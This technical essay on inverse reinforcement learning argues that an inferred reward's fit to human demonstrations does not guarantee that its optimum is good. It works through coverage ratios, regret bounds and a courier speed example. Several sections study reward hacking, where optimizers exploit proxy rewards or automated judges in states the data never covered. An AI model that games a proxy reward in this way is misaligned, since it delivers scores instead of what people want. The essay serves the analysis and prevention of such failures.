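# Why fit to demonstrated behavior does not certify the optimum of an inferred reward

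## Inferring a reward from behavior and measuring its fit

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer what someone wants from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and a computer searches for the behavior that collects the most reward. In the inverse problem, the computer starts with recorded behavior, such as a few hundred drives, and searches for a reward function that would account for it.

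Inferring a reward from behavior is attractive because few people can write down a good reward function for a real task. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. An engineer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but a decent merge also means staying a safe distance behind one car without cutting in right in front of the next, and balancing these takes a lot of trial and error. Recordings of real drivers merging already exist, and a reward could be inferred from them instead. In one early success, researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used the inferred reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced maneuvers.

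The helicopter team went beyond predicting their pilot and used an optimizer to search for the flying that scored highest under the inferred reward. An analyst about to do the same often has one main piece of evidence, that the inferred reward fits people's behavior well, and has to judge whether that is enough.

### Rewards, policies and occupancy

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$ (the positions and speeds of the cars), the person takes an action $a$ (brake, accelerate), and the world moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The true reward $R(s,a)$ is the value the person places on taking action $a$ in state $s$. The analyst does not know $R$ and estimates it with an inferred reward $\hat R(s,a)$. Demonstrations are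 the recorded behavior that the analyst uses to infer $\hat R$ or to check it.

A policy's return is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The optimum is the policy with the highest return under $\hat R$.

Return has a second form, and most of the argument about fit runs through it. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, define the occupancy of a policy as

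$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes these numbers add up to one, so occupancy is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state and action. Now take the reward the policy can expect at step $t$: the probability of each state and action at that step, times the reward there, added up. Weight it by $\gamma^t$, add over all steps, and swap the order of the two sums. The result is

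$$J_R(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Suppose a commuter spends 70% of discounted time on the highway (reward 2 per step), 20% on side streets (reward 1) and 10% in a jam (reward −5). The weighted average reward is 1.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the return is 1.1/(1 − 0.9) = 11. A mountain road that the commuter never takes has zero occupancy. Changing its reward to a million would leave the commuter's return at 11, but would greatly change the return of a policy that uses the road.

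### Two models of how people choose

To infer a reward from behavior, the analyst needs a choice model, an assumption about how a person's reward leads to their actions. A chess player who keeps losing might be trying to win but playing badly, or might be skillfully losing on purpose. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that many pairs of reward and planning process generate the same behavior. The problem is therefore to take the states, actions, transition probabilities, demonstrations and a choice model as given, and find an $\hat R$ under which that model would produce the demonstrations, or come as close as possible.

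The simplest choice model is perfect rationality. The advantage $A_\star(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, minus the return from acting optimally throughout. The best action has advantage zero and every worse action has a negative advantage, so a perfectly rational person takes only actions with advantage zero. This model is brittle, since a single mistake in the demonstrations rules out the true reward. It is also too permissive, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal and therefore explains any behavior. Arora and Doshi trace this difficulty to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's early work on inferring rewards from behavior.

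Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta A_\star(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta A_\star(s,a')\big)}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. Near zero, the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the person's choices approach perfect rationality. If one of two actions returns 1 unit more than the other, a person with $\beta=1$ takes the better one about 73% of the time and a person with $\beta=3$ about 95% of the time. The noise is useful because how often someone takes the worse action indicates how much worse they find it. Many current methods, including IQ-Learn, use a closely related model called maximum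 causal entropy, in which the person maximizes return plus a bonus for randomness.

### Rewards that behavior cannot tell apart

Even unlimited data from a person who fits the choice model exactly would not single out one reward function. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy where it was. So does potential shaping, which picks any function $\Phi$ of the state and pays the person $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ on each move from $s$ to $s'$. Along a trajectory the payments cancel, each one undoing part of the last, until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the starting state $s_0$ is nothing the person can influence. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, accordingly treat two rewards as equivalent when

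$$R'(s,a,s')=\lambda R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),\qquad \lambda>0,$$

where the reward may now depend on the next state too. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities.

How much of the reward can be recovered from behavior depends on the choice model. Skalse and colleagues prove that the full policy of a Boltzmann-rational person with known $\beta$ determines the reward up to shaping and any redistribution of reward among possible next states that preserves its expected value. If the analyst does not know $\beta$, they cannot determine the reward's scale either, since doubling $R$ and halving $\beta$ gives the same choice probabilities. A perfectly rational person reveals less. Their trajectories show which actions are best in the states they visit, but the reward in states they never visit can take nearly any value, as long as going there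 would still be no better than what they did.

An analyst therefore learns very little by subtracting one reward function from another, number by number, without first normalizing both. To compute their EPIC distance, Gleave and colleagues average out the shaping part of each reward, then take the Pearson correlation between what is left, over a distribution of transitions that the analyst chooses. Pearson correlation ignores scale and constant shifts, so it removes those differences too. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a known weighted average of the reward over actions has a known value in each state, which picks out one member of each family.

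Normalizing also has problems. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's averaging step evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that every distance built like EPIC is unsound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee small regret relative to the range of possible returns. Regret is the true reward lost by following the policy that is best under the inferred reward instead of the one that is best under the true reward.

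### The usual checks and the states behind them

Imitating someone well is different from recovering their reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the two separately, imitation by the divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's, and reward recovery by the error in the reward's parameters. In practice, analysts use four checks, each of which is an average or a correlation over some collection of states, and the score alone does not show which collection.

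The basic check of fit is the likelihood of held-out demonstrations. The analyst combines $\hat R$ with the choice model to get a predicted policy $\hat\pi$, then averages $\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)$ over recorded choices not used in fitting. This average covers the states people visited, weighted by how often they visited them (usually without discounting). Kim and colleagues carefully applied this held-out protocol to 52 people who steered a pedestrian across simulated streets and 47 who drove on a simulated highway. They set aside 8 of 40 street maps and 4 of 22 traffic scenarios before any evaluation. Testing on new maps and scenarios guards against overfitting, but the states tested are still ones that come up when people are steering. Tran and colleagues note that demonstrations of a single task typically concentrate in a narrow region of the state space.

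Agreement with people's actions is a coarser measure over the same states. It is the share of states in which the person took the action the model ranks highest. Kim and colleagues raised this accuracy from 54.9% to 64.7% on the street task and from 62.9% to 71.8% on the highway, with five actions to choose from in each, by letting the depth of planning vary from state to state. The older model assumed planning over the full horizon. They also found the new reward consistent with the one the older model had learned, so much of the gain of nine or ten points seems to come from a better account of planning. The accuracy figure therefore measures the reward and the choice model together. Arora and Doshi also warn that when policies are compared action by action, a mismatch in just one state barely changes the score, even when the whole task depends on that state.

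A third check trains a policy on $\hat R$, runs it, and adds up the true reward it collects. The average is now over the states the learned policy visits in the test environment, which brings it closer to the optimum. The analyst needs to know the true reward, so the check is mostly limited to simulations. A game played by people has an official score, but the players may care about other things. Gleave and colleagues show how a wrong reward can pass this check. Suppose a user prefers A to B to C and the inferred reward ranks them A, C, B. If A is reachable in the test environment, the policy goes there and gets a perfect score. If the policy is then deployed where A is out of reach, it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

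The choice of which policy to run also matters. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright, Garg and colleagues' policy scored 3,546 after training on a single demonstration, compared with the expert's 3,533. But their method learns the policy and reward together, with an objective that penalizes distance between the policy's occupancy and the expert's. The score is therefore probably an average over states much like those the expert visited, and it does not show what a new, stronger optimizer would find for the inferred reward.

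Correlating the inferred reward with the known reward is the most direct check and the most flexible, since an analyst can compute the correlation over any set of states. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports the Pearson correlation between the two rewards, and the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, on one shared set of state-action samples. Tran and colleagues provide more information by reporting the correlation separately for states that a task's demonstrations visit and for the remaining states. *IR³* (2026), which compares rewards for language model responses, also reports the overlap between the two rewards' top tenths, because an overall correlation can miss disagreement about the highest-rewarded responses. The overlap averages 91%, and the Spearman correlation is 0.865. The high overlap is reassuring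 about the best responses in the sample, but an optimizer may produce a response unlike any of them.

Garg and colleagues reported in 2021 that their recovered reward on Hopper had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. According to their appendix, the experiment used ten expert demonstrations and compared episode rewards, so each point in the correlation is the total over a whole run of the robot, and rewards for individual states were not compared. The appendix's description does not name the policy that produced the runs, so a reader cannot tell whether they included states an expert would avoid.

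Comparing totals also hides some errors in individual states, because they partly cancel in the sum. In addition, a standard Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so longer runs tend to earn more under the true reward and under almost any estimate that is positive on a typical step. The 0.99 correlation is therefore compatible with a fairly rough reward as well as an excellent one. In the same set of results, the correlation is 0.86 for Half-Cheetah, another simulated robot, and 0.67 for the video game Pong, yet the learned Pong policy scored 19, compared with the expert's 21. Near-expert play evidently does not require a reward that closely tracks the true one. Garg and colleagues caution that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which is an obstacle to reusing them unchanged in another environment.

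A small retest in the documentation of an open-source package, econirl's *IQ-Learn* page, found a similar result. It deserves modest weight because it uses synthetic data and appears to be one developer's work. The main test has 21 states, 3 actions and 2,000 simulated individuals, and the true reward is known. The learned policy came within 0.041 of the true one in total variation, inside the threshold of 0.05, and regret stayed at or below 0.022 when the developer shifted the reward, changed the transitions or removed an action. In every setting tested, however, the method failed to recover the reward itself. A companion page, econirl's *Simulation Study*, describes a safeguard for the extreme case of a dataset with one observed state and one observed action, where the package rejects the run even if every measure other than coverage passes.

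What an analyst would like to know about the optimum is its overestimation, the return it has under the inferred reward minus the return it has under the true one. With both rewards normalized to the same scale, the occupancy formula gives

$$J_{\hat R}(\pi)-J_R(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\big(\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)\big).$$

For the optimum, the weights $\rho_\pi$ depend on how often the optimized policy visits each state and action, while the likelihood and accuracy scores weight states by how often the demonstrators visited them. The coverage ratio measures the gap between the two sets of weights. It is the largest factor by which a policy visits some state and action more often than the demonstrators did. Someone who has to approve the optimization will usually have good scores weighted by the demonstrators' visits, and needs to know which claim about the optimum, if any,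 those scores support.

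## Comparing where people went with where the optimizer goes

A delivery company wants to know how much its couriers value speed. Faster riding means more deliveries per hour, but the danger climbs more steeply than the speed does. Suppose that the true value to a courier of riding at $x$ km/h is

$$V(x)=x-\frac{x^3}{2700}.$$

The company does not know this formula. Its records are of bicycle couriers and cover only speeds from 10 to 20 km/h. Suppose the best case, in which the inference recovers the values at 10, 15 and 20 km/h exactly, as 9.63, 13.75 and 17.04. An analyst fits a straight line to these three points. The line accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the values (an R-squared of 0.996), and its typical error is 0.2.

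Next the company buys mopeds with a top speed of 60 km/h and asks an optimizer for the best speed. The line keeps rising, so the optimizer picks the top speed, where the line predicts a value of 46.8. The true value there is −20. The truly best speed is 30 km/h, which is worth 20. How badly the line misleads the company depends on how fast the new vehicle can go:

| Top speed (km/h) | Predicted value | True value | Overestimation |
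|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 24.6 | 20.0 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 32.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 39.4 | 3.7 | 35.7 |
| 60 | 46.8 | −20.0 | 66.8 |

With a slightly faster vehicle, one with a top speed of 30 km/h, the optimizer would have chosen the truly best speed. Even with a top speed of 40 km/h, the couriers would be better off than on their bicycles, where the three speeds are worth 13.5 on average. The R-squared is 0.996 in every row.

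A better-fitting curve happens to help here, but the improvement in fit gives little indication of how much. A parabola passes through all three points exactly and peaks at 37 km/h, where the true value is 18.1, so its regret is only 1.9. The line and the parabola differ by only 0.004 in R-squared but by about 33 in their predictions at 60 km/h. The parabola predicts 13.3 there, which is still 33 too high. Someone who knew that danger grows with the cube of speed could do better, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the three recovered values.

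### What regret is made of

Call the truly best policy $\pi^\star$ and the optimum of the inferred reward $\pi_{\text{opt}}$. Adding and subtracting each policy's inferred return splits the regret into three parts:

$$J_R(\pi^\star)-J_R(\pi_{\text{opt}})=\underbrace{J_R(\pi^\star)-J_{\hat R}(\pi^\star)}_{\text{underestimation of the best}}+\underbrace{J_{\hat R}(\pi^\star)-J_{\hat R}(\pi_{\text{opt}})}_{\text{zero or less}}+\underbrace{J_{\hat R}(\pi_{\text{opt}})-J_R(\pi_{\text{opt}})}_{\text{overestimation of the optimum}}$$

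The middle part cannot be positive, because the chosen policy has the highest inferred return. Regret is therefore at most the underestimation of the truly best policy plus the overestimation of the chosen one. For the moped, the three parts are −4.6, −22.2 and 66.8, which add up to a regret of 40. The line overestimates the best speed, 30 km/h, by 4.6, so the whole loss comes from overestimating 60 km/h.

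Now suppose that the inferred reward is never off by more than $e$, in any state or for any action. The discount weights in a return sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so no policy's return can be off by more than $e/(1-\gamma)$. Since this limit applies to the underestimation and the overestimation alike,

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $e=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the regret is at most 2, or 0.2 per step. This bound is close to the best possible. Suppose one action is truly worth 1.00 per step and another 0.81. Errors of 0.1, the largest allowed, can change these estimates to 0.90 and 0.91, so the optimizer picks the worse action and loses 0.19 per step.

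Whether a loss of 0.19 is small depends on the range of possible returns. If those two actions were the only ones available, 0.19 is the most the optimizer could have lost, which is why *STARC* measures regret relative to that range.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimize for it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues from the uniform bound that such failures are about generalization, not approximation. If a proxy (a reward that stands in for the true one) is slightly wrong everywhere, optimizing it gives a result only slightly worse than optimizing the true reward. In his examples, the damage comes from places where the proxy is not even roughly right. A British bounty on dead snakes rewarded what the British wanted until people began to farm snakes. Soviet nail factories with a target for the number of nails produced huge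 numbers of tiny, useless ones.

The argument seems right, and it describes the courier well, since the line's error of 0.2 on bicycles is harmless and its error of 66.8 on mopeds is not. But low regret doesn't require the inferred reward to be roughly right everywhere. The reward can be far too low in a state without adding regret, as long as the truly best policy stays away from that state. Errors matter when the reward is too high where the optimizer goes or too low where the best policy goes.

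Uniform accuracy is also hard to come by. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, discuss earlier work that assumes a fixed limit on the error in every state. They report that in many realistic cases a proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states, so the assumption does not apply. Demonstrations could not confirm it anyway. What they can support is an average over the places people went:

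$$\varepsilon_D=\sum_{s,a}\rho_D(s,a)\,\big|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)\big|,$$

where $\rho_D$ is the demonstrators' occupancy. Even a small $\varepsilon_D$ is a generous reading of a good fit, since held-out likelihood scores choices and not rewards. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, make a similar concession about language models. Developers train these models on a reward learned from people's comparisons of responses, and the comparisons typically do not show directly how far that reward is from the true one.

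### Carrying an average error over to a new policy

Grant the analyst a small $\varepsilon_D$. To find what it implies about another policy, multiply and divide by the demonstrators' occupancy:

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi\,|\hat R-R|=\sum_{s,a}\rho_D\,\frac{\rho_\pi}{\rho_D}\,|\hat R-R|\;\le\;K_\pi\,\varepsilon_D,\qquad K_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_D(s,a)}.$$

$K_\pi$ is the coverage ratio. The inequality holds because replacing every ratio with the largest one cannot lower the sum. A policy's average error is at most its coverage ratio times the average error on the demonstrations, so its overestimation is at most $K_\pi\varepsilon_D/(1-\gamma)$. If the optimizer visits no state-action pair more than three times as often as people did, its average error is at most three times the average error on the demonstrations.

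Gleave and colleagues use the same idea to prove a regret bound. If one $K$ is large enough for both the optimum and the truly best policy at every time step, regret is at most $2K/(1-\gamma)$ times the average error. An analyst who can check the reward anywhere could guarantee a finite $K$ by spreading the checks evenly over all possible transitions, but that $K$ may need to be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 100 states and 5 actions that is 50,000, so an average error of 0.001 would allow a loss of up to 100 per step. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no policy can lose more than 1 per step, so the bound rules nothing out.

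Coverage ratios can be large even in ordinary environments. Suppose people spend one step in 10,000 in some state, and the inferred reward is 10 too high there and correct everywhere else. The average error over their behavior is 10/10,000 = 0.001. If an optimizer finds a way to stay in that state, its coverage ratio is 10,000 and the error is 10 on every step, the maximum the bound allows.

A held-out sample would probably not reveal the problem. The chance that 1,000 independent steps all miss the state is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 0.90, and it takes about 30,000 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Real recordings are likely to miss it more often, because successive steps are not independent. A driver who strays onto the hard shoulder stays there for several seconds, so the rare steps come in clumps and most recordings contain none. When a recording does include a visit,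 it is one choice among thousands and barely changes the average likelihood.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyzes a similar problem for language models, in which an automated judge scores outputs in place of a human expert. The paper's setup has one good output and a set of bad ones that the judge mistakenly prefers. Suppose the language model initially produces a bad output once in 1,000 times. The expert scores the good output 0 and a bad one −1, while the judge scores them 0 and 1. On outputs from before training, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. Training multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\beta\times\text{judge's score}}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ is the optimization pressure. The share of bad outputs grows from 0.1% to 13% at $\beta=5$ and 96% at $\beta=10$.

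Checking more ordinary outputs helps little. If there are 1,000 distinct bad outputs, their theorem implies a 95% probability that even 1.8 million expert labels on ordinary outputs would leave enough errors for a strong optimizer to exploit. About 20,000 labels would correct all the errors if the analyst sampled outputs from a distribution that leans toward what an optimizer might produce. The model assumes that the judge learns nothing about other bad outputs from a label on one of them, so a judge that generalized from its corrections would need fewer labels in both cases.

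The coverage ratio is a maximum, so one extreme state can make it large. Tang and colleagues instead average the squared ratio $(\rho_\pi/\rho_D)^2$ over the training data, which gives $1+\chi^2$. They bound the new policy's average error by the coefficient $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times the root-mean-square error in training. For the optimizer that stays in the rare state, the coefficient is 100 and the root-mean-square error is 0.1, so the bound is again 10. The coefficient is at most the square root of the coverage ratio, but the root-mean-square error gives large mistakes more weight, so neither bound is always tighter.

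They also show how to separate mismatch in the prompts users send from mismatch in the responses the model gives. Each has its own coefficient, and the overall coefficient is at most their product. For the couriers, this would separate new streets from new ways of riding. Even if a factor of 3 from the streets and a factor of 4 from the riding each looked tolerable alone, together they could produce a factor of 12.

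### Where people never went

If the optimizer visits a state that no demonstrator visited, the ratio divides by zero and the bound is empty. Tang and colleagues have to assume that this never happens. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, show what happens without such an assumption. They search for the worst true reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy under a reference policy. In states that the reference policy never visits, the correlation places no constraint on the reward, and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. (People may have stayed away for a reason, which is evidence that the bound ignores.)

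This can happen in ordinary household tasks. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) describe a person showing a robot how to carry coffee while keeping it away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops when the person meant that it should keep liquids away from anything water can damage. Both rewards fit the demonstrations, but only the second penalizes carrying a glass of water near a phone. Even a robot that has learned the right preference for the objects it saw may give arbitrary values to objects it did not see. For example, a reward learned from packing a paintbrush for an art class may assign almost any value to molding clay.

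*Inverse reinforcement learning* from fixed recordings, without trying new behavior, is especially prone to learning a reward that is wrong in states the recordings don't cover. *CLARE* (2023) calls this problem reward extrapolation error and attributes it to covariate shift, a change in which states the agent encounters.

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a simulated maze in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Over an expert's transitions, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1, as small as the sampling error they got when they compared the true reward with itself. But a policy trained on Mirage got a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for one trained on the true reward.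 When they mixed the expert's transitions with random movement, which sometimes reached the spot, the distance rose to 0.397.

Mirage shows that a reward can score almost perfectly on expert behavior and still have a terrible optimum. But Gleave and colleagues designed it to make the measure fail, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. Two other rewards in the same experiment are better evidence, since an algorithm learned them from demonstrations. The algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a reward and a policy side by side, and the policies from the two runs did well, with true returns of −5.43 and −5.05. When they trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, the returns were −27.3 and −30.7.

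The optimizer is unlikely to have caused the failed training run, because the same training succeeded on the true reward and both learned rewards were far from the true one by EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies took but failed on the different transitions a new policy takes as it learns. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the same kind of failure in rewards learned from preferences, and finds that its severity can depend on the reward model's design and the makeup of the training data.

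An inferred reward can be right even when the bound is empty. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, two rewards learned by other methods, one from reward labels and one from preference comparisons, still worked after the wall moved. Policies trained on them in the new maze earned −6.30 and −5.04, compared with −6.59 for a policy trained on the true reward. In some environments, even a wrong reward does no harm. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same and regret is zero. Outside the demonstrations, the inferred reward may be right or wrong, and the analyst cannot tell which from the fit.

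### Beating the demonstrators

To bound regret, the analyst has to bound how much the inferred reward underestimates the truly best policy. Nobody knows what that policy is, so its coverage ratio is also unknown. If the inferred reward badly undervalues a route that no courier has tried, the optimizer will avoid it, and neither the demonstrations nor the optimizer's behavior will reveal the missed opportunity.

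A comparison with the demonstrators avoids this difficulty. Write $\pi_D$ for their policy and $O(\pi)$ for the overestimation of a policy. Then

$$J_R(\pi_{\text{opt}})-J_R(\pi_D)=\underbrace{J_{\hat R}(\pi_{\text{opt}})-J_{\hat R}(\pi_D)}_{\text{predicted gain}}-O(\pi_{\text{opt}})+O(\pi_D).$$

The demonstrators' own overestimation can be negative, but never below $-\varepsilon_D/(1-\gamma)$, so

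$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\text{predicted gain}-O(\pi_{\text{opt}})-\frac{\varepsilon_D}{1-\gamma}.$$

The truly best policy no longer appears in the expression. An analyst can compute the predicted gain by scoring the demonstrations and the optimum with the inferred reward, and fit (on the generous reading) limits the last term. The analyst then needs only a bound on the overestimation at the optimum. For the moped, the predicted gain is 46.8 − 13.5 = 33.3, and the line's errors on the bicycle speeds cancel out. The mopeds are therefore an improvement only if the line overestimates the reward at 60 km/h by less than 33.3. The actual overestimate is 66.8, so the couriers end up 33.5 worse off.

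Doing no worse than the demonstrators is a lower standard than low regret. An optimum can beat the demonstrators and still fall far short of the best policy, which would disappoint someone who built the system to find something much better than current practice. But the standard is a natural minimum for deciding whether to approve an optimization.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by the same standard. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, and they define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing that proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earned. In a traffic simulation, for example, the true goal is to minimize total commuting time and the proxy is average vehicle speed. The two are clearly correlated under a common model of human driving. In this and three other realistic settings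 (pandemic control, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained on human feedback), the correlation broke down when they optimized the proxy, and the resulting policy earned less true reward than the base policy. Several of these environments are established test cases for reward hacking, so finding it in all four does not indicate how common it is.

Liu and colleagues turn the correlation into a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation under the reference policy, and let $z$ be the predicted per-step gain over that policy, in standard deviations of the proxy. If the optimized policy never leaves the states and actions that the reference policy visits, its true per-step gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

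$$r\,z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-z^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9 and a predicted gain of 2, the true gain is at least 0.93 when $\chi^2=8$. When $\chi^2=24$, this lower bound falls to −0.15, so the policy might do slightly worse than the reference. If the policy stays in a state that the reference policy visits once in 10,000 steps, $\chi^2$ is 9,999 and the lower bound is −42. Raising the correlation to 0.99 improves that only to −12, so staying closer to the reference policy helps far more than using a better proxy.

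### Measuring the gap before optimizing in earnest

An analyst can check where the optimizer goes before anyone acts on its output. The first step is to run the optimal policy in a simulator, record how much discounted time it spends in each state-action pair, and do the same count for the demonstrations. If the simulator was fitted to the same demonstrations, its predictions about unfamiliar states are also guesses.

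Most real states are too finely detailed to count individually, so the analyst has to group them, and a poor grouping can hide the difference that matters. If the delivery company groups its records by street and hour, the mopeds may seem to go where the bicycles went. Only a grouping that includes speed shows that the mopeds are entirely outside the data. Grouping requires a measure of similarity, and an example from Amin and colleagues illustrates how hard it is to choose the right one. An image-based measure matches a paintbrush with a dish scrubber, and a word-based one matches it with a toothbrush, but for someone packing art supplies the nearest match is molding clay.

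When counting is impractical, the analyst can train a classifier on equal numbers of steps from the demonstrations and the optimum to predict which source a step came from. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that a step came from the optimum, the ratio of the optimum's occupancy to the demonstrations' occupancy there is about $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.99 means a ratio of 99. Laidlaw and colleagues use such a network to estimate how far an optimized policy has moved from the base policy. The estimates are least reliable where demonstrations are scarce, because $p$ is close to 1 whether the true ratio is 1,000 or infinite.

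*The Coverage Principle* (2025), a study of language models, argues for looking at the whole distribution of such ratios, since an average can miss what happens in the tail. It also cautions that in general nobody can estimate this distribution, because it depends on an unknown probability density. With demonstrations, the unknown is how often people would visit a state missing from the sample. If 1,000 independent steps include no visit, the true share of steps spent there could be anything from zero to 0.3%.

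A workable summary comes from *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), which splits the mismatch into two numbers. The analyst picks a tolerable ratio $C$, then measures $\kappa(C)$, the share of the policy's time in places where its ratio exceeds $C$ or where there are no data at all. If the error never exceeds some limit $B$, the policy's average error is at most

$$C\,\varepsilon_D+B\,\kappa(C).$$

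Suppose $C=5$, the average error on the demonstrations is 0.02, the policy spends 5% of its time beyond the limit, and $B=10$. The familiar part contributes at most 0.1 and the unfamiliar part at most 0.5. Halving the error on the demonstrations would lower the total bound by 0.05, while halving the time in unfamiliar places would lower it by 0.25. The weak point is $B$, because fit to the demonstrations can't supply it. Assumptions about smoothness or known features can, if the analyst can defend them.

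The last figure to report is how much of the predicted reward the optimum earns outside the demonstrations. A raw share is misleading, because adding a constant to every reward changes it without changing any decision. Measuring each reward from the demonstrators' average fixes this, and the total is then the predicted gain. (Potential shaping can still move reward from one state to another, so the analyst should normalize the reward first.)

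Suppose the demonstrators average a reward of 1.0 per step. The optimal policy spends 80% of its time in familiar states, with a predicted reward of 1.2 per step, and 20% in unfamiliar states, with a predicted reward of 6. The familiar states add 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to its predicted gain over the demonstrators and the unfamiliar states add 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, so 86% of the gain comes from the unfamiliar states. Picking the highest-scoring policy also tends to inflate its score, which needs a separate correction.

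The same numbers give a break-even point. If the analyst trusts the familiar part, the policy beats the demonstrators as long as the unfamiliar states are truly worth more than 0.2 per step on average. The predicted value is 6, so the margin is comfortable unless the unfamiliar states could be harmful. For the mopeds, all of the predicted gain lies outside the demonstrations, and the break-even point is 13.5. The company would have to believe that couriers value riding through city traffic at 60 km/h as much as an average bicycle ride, which it could check by asking them before buying any mopeds.

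## Working out what people's unchosen options reveal

Couriers pass the road tunnel every day and could ride through it against the traffic, but none in the delivery company's records does. The obvious reason is that the ride would be terrifying. If so, its absence from the records is good evidence that its value is low. Yet bounds based on the coverage ratio are empty for this ride, so they allow it to have any value.

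The options people didn't choose provide the best argument for trusting an inferred reward outside the states they visited. A method with a choice model already uses this evidence, because it has to explain what people did given everything they could have done. An analyst can also work out how strong the evidence is.

### Options that a perfectly rational person declines

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Their condition is easiest to derive when the reward depends only on the state. Let $V(s)$ be the person's return from state $s$ under their usual policy $\pi$. The person collects $R(s)$ and then carries on from the next state. With $R$ and $V$ written as columns of numbers, one entry per state,

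$$V=R+\gamma P_\pi V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R.$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities under the person's own choices, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A perfectly rational person cannot gain by trying some other action $a$ once and then going back to the usual policy. Both plans begin by collecting $R(s)$, so they differ only in where they lead:

$$\big(P_\pi(s)-P_a(s)\big)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every state }s\text{ and declined action }a,$$

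where $P_a(s)$ is the row of probabilities for the next state after action $a$. The condition works in the other direction too, because if no single switch improves a policy, no other policy beats it.

Suppose a commuter always chooses the highway, worth 2 per step, over a mountain road that rejoins the highway one step later. With $\gamma=0.9$, staying on the highway is worth 20, and the detour is worth the mountain road's reward plus 0.9 × 20 = 18. Since the commuter declines the detour, the mountain road's reward is at most 2. This rules out a reward of a million, even though the commuter's trips contain no data about the mountain road.

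The inequality limits how good the mountain road can be, but not how bad. The road may be slightly duller than the highway, or it may be lethal. It may also be exactly as good, because the inequality allows ties. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the all-zero reward always satisfies the inequality. Halving any reward that satisfies it gives another that does, and repeated halving approaches the all-zero reward, under which every comparison is a tie. An optimizer given the all-zero reward could take the mountain road every time without scoring any worse.

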